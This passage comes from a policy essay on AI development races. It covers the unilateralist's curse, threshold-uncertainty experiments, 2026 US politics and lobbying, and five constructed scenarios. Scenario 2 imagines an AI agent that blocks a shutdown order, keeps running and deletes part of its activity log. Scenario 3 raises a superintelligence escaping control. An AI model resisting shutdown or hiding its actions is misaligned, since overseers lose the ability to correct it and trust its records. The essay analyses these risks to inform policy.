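Developers can reduce the curse without talking to each other. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each member of a group of four should act only if it estimates a step's value at above 1, assuming that harmful and beneficial steps are equally common and that errors are as large as the typical value at stake. A step worth −1 would then go ahead about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if each member acted on any positive estimate. Few beneficial steps would be lost, because a step worth +1 would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time (own calculation).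 *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is mainly a problem for people who ignore the chance that they are wrong.

But a developer in a race has a reason to ignore this advice. Even if it thinks deployment would be bad for the world, it may prefer to go first if it expects a rival to deploy anyway. The curse also fits a single irreversible release better than a gradual race, in which each company goes a little faster and can still change its mind.

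### Why each side must know that the other is afraid

Two governments may both be frightened enough to pause and still race, because neither knows that the other is afraid. The next table shows how sure a state level with its rival must be that the rival will pause before it pauses too, when *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and it perceives a risk of 15 per cent (own calculation).

| How bad the state thinks a catastrophe is, *C* | Confidence it needs that its rival will pause |
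|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |

A more frightened state therefore needs less trust in its rival before it will pause. But at *C* = 3, it still needs almost even odds that the rival will pause, and so does the rival. Suppose each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other is equally frightened. If it is certain that a frightened rival would pause, 60 per cent is enough. If it thinks there is only a 75 per cent chance that a frightened rival would trust it enough to pause, the overall chance of a pause falls to 45 per cent, and it races (own calculation). Leaders who privately agree about the danger can therefore end up racing, even though each would have paused if they had been able to share their views.

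Talking may help a little. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which players facing a shared loss answered simple questions, such as whether they expected the group to reach its target. Even this limited communication made groups more likely to act. The most cooperative players were optimistic and asked others to give more, while those who gave little seemed to lose hope quickly.

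In a race, though, a state that isn't afraid has a reason to pretend it is, because it would like its rival to pause. A state gives better evidence of its fear by doing something an unworried state would not want to do, such as delaying its best project where others can see it.

First moves may matter for the same reason. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) has language models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed for people. It compares the results with simple strategies, including two that copy the other player's last move but begin differently. If two copiers both begin safely, they stay safe. If one begins unsafely, perhaps because it is less worried, they swap moves every round and each is unsafe half of the time. Where the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, the winner then faces a risk of about 45 per cent (own calculation). In the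 human experiment, a player's first choice helped to predict later ones, though this finding comes only from an exploratory analysis.

### Experiments on uncertain thresholds

Climate economists have tested how groups behave when they know that a catastrophe is possible but not what will trigger it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15.

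Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range centred on 150, from which a computer later drew the threshold. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

The theory predicts a sharp change between narrow and wide ranges. Suppose everyone else is contributing enough to reach the top of the range. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95 (its price minus the €0.05 it would have returned). With a range of 10 chips, this raises the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, which costs the player €1.50 on average, so cheating doesn't pay. With a range of 20 chips it costs only €0.75, so cheating does pay. The dividing line is

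15/0.95 = 15.8 chips.

| Threshold | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. With any wider range, only one group out of 30 had any chance, and its chance was 7 per cent.

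People coped much better when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that groups could still cooperate in that case. If AI is similar, disagreement about whether a catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone may do less harm than disagreement about which systems are likely to cause one.

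Real competitors may learn more about the danger as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), with 240 people in Australia who played a game in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player started with $40, could contribute up to $4 a round, and lost 90 per cent of what they had left if the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

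| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, so five rounds of uncertainty had not permanently ruined cooperation. The evidence that it saved more groups is weaker. With only ten groups per condition, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could easily be due to chance, and only two of the ten groups given the precise warning contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

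For AI, this suggests that a vague warning might achieve little even if everyone believed it. A warning that "superintelligence could be dangerous" leaves each developer free to think that its next model is still safe. A reliable test of which systems could escape their makers' control would do more to help developers agree on when to stop. But a vague warning is probably better than none, because Hurlstone and colleagues report that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold.

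The experiments are only a rough guide to an AI race, where most of the differences make cooperation harder. Nobody in the experiments could win a decisive advantage by contributing least. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, nine generous players could have reached 150 chips without the tenth, whereas one careless developer might cause a catastrophe alone. Unlike AI developers, the players also knew the odds. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when the odds are unknown, while others find no significant difference.

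All the players also had the same information, so the experiments tested shared uncertainty rather than disagreement. Disagreement could be worse. If half of a group were sure that 140 chips were enough and the other half that it took 160, the first half would see no point in contributing the last 20. But an AI race has only a few serious competitors, who can watch each other for years, so cooperation should be easier than among ten strangers.

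### How disagreement can help

If everyone had to agree before anyone acted, a false alarm could stop useful work for a long time. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice to conform, because much progress came from mavericks whom most people opposed at the time. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this admission as a serious weakness in their case. Bostrom and colleagues' response is that people may remember the unilateral acts that went well better than those that went badly.

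Humanity also survived its past mistakes. A good record with survivable gambles is little evidence about a gamble that could end in extinction, although it is a fair argument against treating every new AI product as that kind of gamble.

Agreeing on precautions too early can also do harm. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) builds on a model in which companies earn money from ordinary products on the way to a final prize, and a disaster wipes out only the gains of those who took risks. If the prize is close and skipping precautions makes a company one and a half times as fast, the group does better with precautions once the risk of disaster is above 33 per cent, but companies tend to skip them until it is above 78 per cent (own calculation from the paper's formulas). A regulator is useful between those two values, but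 one who believed the risk was 40 per cent when it was really 20 would impose precautions that left the group worse off. If the prize is a long way off and the risk is low, companies in the model can be too careful, and a regulator should encourage them to go faster.

That argument is weaker if a disaster would harm everyone, because the group would then want precautions at a much lower risk. Sceptics are still useful in that case because they test claims of danger. Edward Teller was right to raise his fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and it was also useful that his colleagues calculated that it probably wouldn't. If they had deferred to him, nobody would have learned that the danger was small.

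Disagreement is most useful when people reach their views independently. A majority vote among five developers works well because their errors tend to cancel, but it would lose that advantage if they all adopted the prevailing opinion before voting. Bostrom and colleagues suggest keeping the benefit by following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", which means that people go on arguing for their own view but leave the decision to the group. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and the work resumed. But those biologists weren't competing for control of the world, and a developer that believed it was doing so would find it much harder to accept being outvoted.

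### Whether racing makes people doubt the danger

People in a race have a motive to believe that it is safe. The thought that their work might kill everybody is unpleasant, and a company that admitted this risk would find it harder to recruit staff and reassure investors. If this motive affects their beliefs, being in a race could remove the fear that might have made them more cautious.

Experiments on shared resources offer some indirect support. When people are less certain how much of a resource there is, they tend to overestimate it and take too much. This may be wishful thinking, or people may be bad at judging wide ranges. AI developers are also uncertain how far they can safely go, and would prefer the limit to be high.

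Racing hasn't made the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic deny the danger in public. All three signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Rotblat didn't lose his fear either, but worked on the atomic bomb because he was more afraid of a German one. Motivated belief may therefore take a subtler form than denial, in which a developer accepts that AI is dangerous but convinces itself that it is the safest one to build it.

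Optimism among racers could also come from selection. People who think AI is safe are more likely to start or join an AI company, and worried people are more likely to leave. Tan notes that several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. The unilateralist's curse has a similar effect, because the most optimistic of five unbiased developers will overestimate the value of going ahead by 1.16 standard deviations on average (own calculation). An observer who looked only at the developer that went first would therefore see overconfidence even if racing had changed nobody's mind.

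The surveys don't settle the matter. In Field's survey, researchers in industry agreed only slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks, and he asked each of them only once. It would be more informative to ask the same people before they joined a company and again a few years later, and to compare them with people who had turned down similar jobs.

If racing biased every developer's estimate upwards by even half a standard deviation, the chance that at least one of five would deploy the harmful system in the earlier example would rise from 58 to 84 per cent (own calculation). The developers couldn't remove this bias by voting among themselves, because they would all share it, so they would need the judgement of somebody with nothing to gain from the race.

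## How public doubt reaches companies and governments

The public doesn't build AI, so its beliefs affect a race only if they influence the people who do. Voters choose the politicians who pass laws, approve treaties and fund safety research. People also influence companies directly, as customers and employees. Doubt about the danger can weaken public pressure for caution through all of these routes, and through some of them a minority of doubters is enough to weaken it.

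### Elections and laws

A law can slow all the companies it covers at once, so none falls behind the others by obeying it. A voter who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to want such a law, or to punish a politician who blocks it.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that worried voters can get politicians' attention. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and dozens of them had campaigned against technology companies. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 43 cities also voted to restrict data centres. It quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, who expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the AI industry's campaign money.

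However, a majority in Congress is not enough to pass most bills, which need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each house. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives (own calculation). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this obstacle because it favours light rules that President Trump might accept.

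Thirty-four senators can therefore sustain a veto, whatever most of the country thinks. Opponents of regulation only need to maintain enough doubt among those senators' voters and donors, without persuading the wider public that AI is safe.

States can act without Congress. State legislators had introduced about 370 AI-related measures by June 2026, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers, according to Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. The federal government has tried to stop some of these laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws 99 to 1, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds.

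That pressure may have worked in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI law, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

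The next Congress will probably decide how much freedom states keep to regulate AI. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to another proposal that would block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

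### Treaties

American law can't slow a Chinese company, so if the US government fears a foreign rival, it needs an agreement with that rival's government. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which means 34 senators can block it.

In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year but never asked the Senate to approve it. The Senate's resolution was based on objections to the cost and to the exemption for competitors, and it didn't deny that the climate was warming. Senators who fully accept the danger of AI could raise the same objections to an AI treaty.

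A president can also make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can usually abandon it without the Senate as well.

### Public money, customers and employees

Public money can make restraint easier by speeding up safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the faster safety research moves, the less companies give up by keeping pace with it. Taxpayers who see no danger have little reason to fund that research, but public worry doesn't guarantee funding either. Ferguson puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the American AI Safety Institute, at $10 million, which is less than a leading laboratory pays one senior researcher.

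Public alarm has led to government spending before. Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had created NASA and approved large sums for science education. But Americans were alarmed about a rival, and the money helped them compete.

Customers can act faster than governments. In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans, might destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and in 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs, three years before the government banned most uses of them in sprays. Those shoppers could read the label and buy a roll-on deodorant instead. Someone who uses a chatbot can't see how carefully its maker is handling the next model, so customer pressure is probably weaker for AI, even among people who are afraid.

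Employees know more and are harder to replace. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules and planned to give another $25 million. He dropped the second gift after OpenAI's staff strongly objected, according to NDTV Profit. Employees can therefore change how an executive spends his own money, but that is much less than changing whether the company trains a model. Even if they slowed their own company, its rivals could carry on.

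Pressure from employees depends on what they believe, and their views can differ from the public's. If the most worried employees resign, as some have, those who remain may put less pressure on the company.

### What the two sides spent

Two networks of campaign groups fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, while Public First wants stricter oversight. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit and from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

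| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the Democratic congressional primary defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. It spent $8 million opposing him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone doesn't explain the result.

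The networks' donations also failed to guarantee agreement from the politicians they backed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state rules that its funders oppose. Both networks largely withdrew from the general election. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

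The money may matter more in Congress than it did in elections. A donor who gains access to a few lawmakers can help weaken or delay a bill, and doing that takes far fewer votes than passing one.

### How companies can organise doubt

The tobacco industry developed the best-known method of using doubt to delay government action. After research linked smoking to cancer, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in December 1953. The next month they published an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers that questioned the evidence and promised more research. An industry memo from 1969 described the method with the words "Doubt is our product." Governments were unlikely to act while the link to cancer seemed open to question, so the companies didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe.

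Other industries adopted the tactic of publicizing doubt in debates over acid rain and global warming. ExxonMobil's scientists supported the main findings of climate science while the company's publicity stressed uncertainty. These campaigns targeted officials and the public, whom they could influence without persuading scientists.

AI would suit a campaign to spread doubt about its dangers. AI companies employ many of the people best able to judge the danger, whereas most of the doctors who studied smoking didn't work for tobacco companies. Some AI companies also run the search engines and social networks where people look for information. The uncertainty is also harder to resolve than it was for climate change, because nobody can safely build a superintelligence to see whether it escapes, while climate scientists can demonstrate in a laboratory how carbon dioxide traps heat.

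AI companies cannot easily spread doubt that AI will be powerful, since they are asking investors for trillions of dollars on the promise that it will be very capable. If they organised a campaign of doubt, they would do better to dispute the danger and tell the public that AI will be powerful and safe, which is the belief that makes a race most reckless.

So far there is little sign of a tobacco-style campaign. Tobacco executives denied that smoking was dangerous, whereas several heads of AI companies have publicised the danger of AI. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Ferguson quotes Leading the Future as arguing that rules would "stifle innovation" and help China to gain superiority in AI, which a voter can accept while still believing that AI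 is dangerous.

Companies can also avoid regulation by sounding worried. An oil company may advertise its care for the environment, and an AI company may likewise voice concern and make voluntary promises in the hope that a law will seem unnecessary.

### Honest doubt and useful alarm

Sceptics can be right whatever their motives, and many have no commercial interest in the question. In the 1960s leading AI researchers predicted that machines would match people within a generation, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was right to doubt it. The field later lost much of its funding when the predictions failed. Cautious researchers then had an honest reason to distrust talk of superintelligence, because earlier predictions had been wrong, as well as a selfish wish to protect their funding.

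It is more useful to compare what companies say in public with what they know in private. Internal documents eventually exposed the tobacco companies. Fiefia's bill in Utah would let people make that comparison sooner for AI companies by requiring them to report incidents and protecting employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 but plans to bring it back.

Alarm about AI can also serve particular interests. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that people deliberately use stories about superintelligence for political ends, and that governments have concentrated on speculative future systems. Regulation could also favour established companies, as critics of Amodei's call to pace the frontier have warned. For example, a mandatory audit costing $5 million would take 5 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $100 million, but only 0.01 per cent if it earned $50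 billion (own calculation).

Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by regulating only the most powerful models, which small companies can't afford to build. Established companies also disagree about what helps them, since Anthropic funded one side of the 2026 campaign and OpenAI's president funded the other. Anthropic might profit from stricter rules, but that isn't evidence for or against AI being dangerous.

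### Whether agreement on the science must come first

The history of the ozone layer suggests that governments can sign a treaty before scientists agree, so doubt alone doesn't have to prevent one.

For a decade after the first warning about CFCs, estimates of the eventual damage went up and down. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but scientists still disagreed about its cause when two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Much of the decisive evidence came out in the following months. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved it 83 to 0, and in 1990 the treaty's member countries agreed to eliminate the chemicals altogether.

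Climate scientists, by contrast, agreed more and more while policy lagged. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded that people had probably caused most of the recent warming. The United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol that same year, and global emissions kept rising.

Organised doubt and cost both contributed to the difference. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, expected to be able to sell substitutes. The American government calculated that the United States would gain by cutting CFCs even if no other country did. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Cutting carbon emissions, by contrast, meant replacing the fuels that supplied most of the world's energy, and each country could hope that others would do it.

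Agreement on the science was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a treaty. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 did agree, however, that CFCs might do serious harm, and they could reduce the risk at low cost. They would have been less likely to sign if most had thought there was no danger.

Like CFCs, advanced AI has few producers. But if a small lead would let a rival dominate the world, those who hold back could lose far more than anyone did through restraint on ozone or climate, since no substitute product would make up for that loss. The Montreal Protocol is more encouraging as a model of how to begin, because its members started with limits that most of them could accept and tightened them as the evidence improved.

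### When the public fears the wrong thing

Public alarm can also speed up a race if people fear a rival more than the technology. In the late 1950s, journalists and Democratic politicians publicly accused President Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. Eisenhower doubted that it was ahead, partly because of photographs from spy planes, but he couldn't publish them without revealing the flights.

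John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and narrowly won the presidency. His officials soon found that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union, but he still enlarged the missile programme, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The Air Force had wanted even more, so public alarm was only one of the pressures on him.

In that case, more public doubt would have slowed the race, because doubting a rival's strength removes a reason to hurry. Doubt about a danger that competitors share has the opposite effect, since it removes a reason for care. When Trump postponed an order on AI oversight in May 2026, he cited competition with China. He told reporters, "We're leading China," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that.

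Ferguson draws a more hopeful lesson from the same period. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and afterwards they turned towards arms control. He argues that the United States and China should pursue arms control for AI before they have a comparable crisis.

### What moved governments in 2026

The order that Trump postponed in May would have set up a voluntary system for federal agencies to review advanced models before release. Politico, as cited by Ferguson, attributed the delay to opposition from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. In June Trump signed a weaker version asking some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. About two-thirds of Americans were already worried about AI's rapid development, so in this case one influential sceptic seems to have affected policy more than public opinion did.

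Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", after July's break-in at Hugging Face and Amodei's call in September to "pace the frontier". The letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. It represents expert opinion, and its signatories may have been responding to the summer's incidents as well as to one another.

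Trump's answer was "full speed ahead", as Oliphant (2026) put it in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*. Within days, though, his government agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits, but AP notes that it leaves open the possibility of later regulation.

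Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent added that the two countries would go on competing for supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

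Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. It also mentions a series of technology outages that had led Trump to replace his cyber director. The announcement came 17 days after his party's defeat in the midterms, so the outages, the election and a long negotiation could all have contributed to it.

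Tighter limits on chip sales to China might slow China, but they wouldn't make American companies more careful.

Campaigners are now trying to use public concern to halt the development of advanced AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign, with a budget of at least $1 million, to stop all development of the most advanced AI. Its model is the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which drew one of the largest crowds in American history to New York in June 1982. The House passed a resolution in favour of a freeze the next year, but the superpowers never adopted one. President Reagan later signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles, though historians still disagree about how much the movement helped.

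| Event in 2026 | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Weakening of the June order | Persuasion by an insider |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Expert opinion, after incidents |
| White House accord | Incidents and persuasion by company leaders |
| City votes on data centres | Public opinion, mostly about local costs |
| Tighter chip controls | The Nvidia scandal |
| New AI bills in Congress | Public opinion and incidents |
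| "Joint guardrails" with China | Unclear |

These judgements are tentative, because incidents also change opinion and politicians rarely explain all their reasons. But about two-thirds of Americans were worried about the speed of AI both in the spring and in September, while Trump moved from postponing a voluntary review to signing an accord and promising guardrails. Nearly constant concern can't by itself explain that change. It may have made the change politically easier, while incidents and company leaders may have determined the timing.

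## Scenarios of each condition and of both together

A scenario is a story about how events might unfold. It is plausible if each step has a stated cause and early signs that people could see. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by Kokotajlo, tests policies with detailed stories, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". The legal site Lawfare explains this as spelling out how a proposal might work in practice. Other groups start from the main uncertainties and combine them. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, written for British policymakers, turns six uncertainties into five contrasting futures. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* combines whether AI research speeds up or levels off with whether one developer dominates or several compete, but it doesn't cover whether people believe in the danger.

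Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has a 17 per cent chance (own calculation). An early sign of a scenario is useful only if it would be less likely in the others. Politicians boast of leading the world in almost any race, for instance, so their boasts do little to show which scenario is unfolding.

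The five scenarios that follow are constructed examples with imaginary countries, companies and figures, although several steps resemble events of 2026.

### Constructed scenario 1: leaders dismiss a danger that voters fear

Two-thirds of a country's voters think AI is developing too fast, but the president and his advisers regard loss of control as science fiction. Four companies are within a few months of each other and copy each other's discoveries so quickly that nobody expects any of them to dominate.

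The government first addresses the complaints that cost the least to fix. It pays for retraining and makes data centres cover the cost of their own power, which satisfies many voters because they worried most about jobs and electricity bills. The legislature then passes a bill requiring outside tests of new models, but the president vetoes it and the legislature lacks the votes to override him. A company that tests its models for eight weeks now loses customers to one that tests for two weeks, so within a year all four companies have cut their testing to two weeks.

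Harm becomes more likely because companies no longer run some tests. Each release carries a small risk, but the risks accumulate. If the companies together release 12 major systems a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within five years is 45 per cent. Longer tests that halved the risk of each release would cut this to 26 per cent (own calculation).

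The clearest early sign would be shorter test periods described in the documents companies publish with their models. Another would be officials talking about AI only in terms of jobs and electricity.

This scenario is probably the easiest of the five to avert, because a country that restrains its own companies doesn't risk being dominated. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the United States should regulate AI at home first and then invite China to match its rules. He expects this to slow China too, since Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Even leaders who dismiss the danger could make companies pay for the accidents they cause. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies counted society's losses from a disaster as well as their own.

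### Constructed scenario 2: researchers split after an ambiguous incident

Two rival powers are building advanced AI, and neither expects a small lead to matter much. They have begun safety talks. Then an AI agent that manages experiments for a company in one of the countries blocks an order to shut it down. It runs for another nine hours and deletes part of its activity log.

The company's engineers say that someone told the agent to keep the experiments going no matter what, and that it obeyed too literally. Outside researchers suspect that the agent was protecting itself and hiding the evidence, but they can't check because the company treats the surviving records as trade secrets.

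The company's government quotes the engineers, because new rules would mainly affect its own industry. The rival government quotes the outside researchers, but its own experts assure it that its systems are designed differently and couldn't do the same thing. Each government asks for rules that would mostly restrain the other, and the talks stall.

Weak evidence can widen a disagreement even if everyone interprets it in the same way. Suppose that before the incident one expert put the chance that such agents resist control at 10 per cent, and another put it at 60 per cent. If the incident is twice as likely when agents do resist control, the two estimates should rise to 18 and 75 per cent, so the gap grows from 50 points to 57. If the incident is 50 times as likely, they should rise to 85 and 99 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 14 points (own calculation).

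Nobody is hurt until a year or two later, when a much more capable agent with the same fault causes harm. The fault is still there because neither country ran the experiments that would have exposed it.

A similar dispute occurs in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025. Researchers at the leading company disagree about whether their AI is trying to follow instructions or only to earn rewards, and have no way to find out. The company puts the burden of proof on the worried researchers.

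Early signs would include government panels made up only of domestic experts, and companies that publish conclusions without the records behind them. To avert the scenario, the two governments would have to agree, before any incident, on who could see the records and which experiments would settle a dispute. Kokotajlo describes one way to protect secrets. Foreign auditors would bring an AI on a sealed device, let it inspect a company's computers and report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and then destroy the device. Nobody has yet built the equipment this would need.

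### Constructed scenario 3: a lead of months becomes dominance

Governments and companies all accept that superintelligence could escape control. Two countries each have one leading project, and one project is three months ahead. AI systems now do nearly all of that project's research.

The frontrunner stops selling access to its best model, so its rival can't train on the model's answers, and guards the weights too well for anyone to steal them. Its AI systems improve their successors, which then do research faster still. By August 2027 in the story *AI 2027*, AI makes American research 25 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and Chinese research, which is two months behind, 10 times as fast. If American research sped up from 10 to 25 times in those two months, the two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress (own calculation).

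The frontrunner in the constructed scenario meant to use its lead for safety. But at 25 times the ordinary pace, even a three-week pause for tests would mean giving up 17 months of ordinary progress (own calculation). Its managers keep putting off the pause until they are further ahead. Meanwhile, its government begins to plan a cyberattack that would disarm the rival.

The system may escape because nobody finished testing it, or it may stay obedient and let a handful of people dictate to everyone else. Both harms remain possible even if the managers agree about the danger, because they also fear what the rival would do if it won.

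An outsider might notice that AI capabilities were growing faster than the supply of chips and staff, or that a company had stopped releasing its best models. A government could slow this progress by limiting how much computing power companies use for research. Kokotajlo suggests a rule reserving 80 per cent of it for serving customers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning superintelligence until people can develop it safely. It acknowledges that the agreement would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. A frontrunner would find these drawbacks hardest to accept when victory seemed close, so such an agreement probably has to come before AI takes over most of the research.

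### Constructed scenario 4: a false belief in a decisive lead

An AI company tells investors that its system now runs its own research. In fact, its engineers still have to correct most of the system's work. The false claim leads to an attack in five steps:

1. The company refuses outside tests, because it fears that competitors would learn its methods.
2. A rival country's intelligence analysts hear the claim and notice that the company is buying a great deal of electricity.
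3. The analysts assume the worst, because politicians blamed them for missing the last breakthrough. They report a 30 per cent chance that the company's government will be able to destroy their country's nuclear weapons within six months.
4. Their president orders hidden sabotage of the data centre's power supply, since the risk seems small compared with being left defenceless.
5. The sabotage also cuts off power to a city and its hospitals. The victim can't tell whether this is the whole attack or the start of a war, and strikes back.

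Everyone might have been safe if the president had waited, because the company's government might never have dared to attack. Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, reports the argument that even a 95 per cent effective nuclear first strike would be an enormous gamble. If it were aimed at 400 warheads, 20 would survive (own calculation). But the president couldn't count on the other government being deterred.

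Early signs would be foreign hackers exploring the power supplies of data centres and a growing gap between a company's claims and independent test results. The company could prevent the scenario by letting outsiders check its claims.

The proposal in *AI 2040: Plan A* would also make sabotage less deadly. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could destroy them without killing anyone, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. That might keep sabotage from turning into war, but it wouldn't make the analysts' report any more accurate.

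### Constructed scenario 5: one side doubts the danger and both expect the winner to take all

Two evenly matched states believe that the first to build superintelligence will rule the other. One is worried, and puts the chance that a hurried system would cause a catastrophe at 15 per cent. The other is more confident and puts it at 1 per cent. The worried state proposes a pause, but the confident state suspects a trick and refuses. The worried state then races too, which the confident state takes as proof that its rival was never really afraid.

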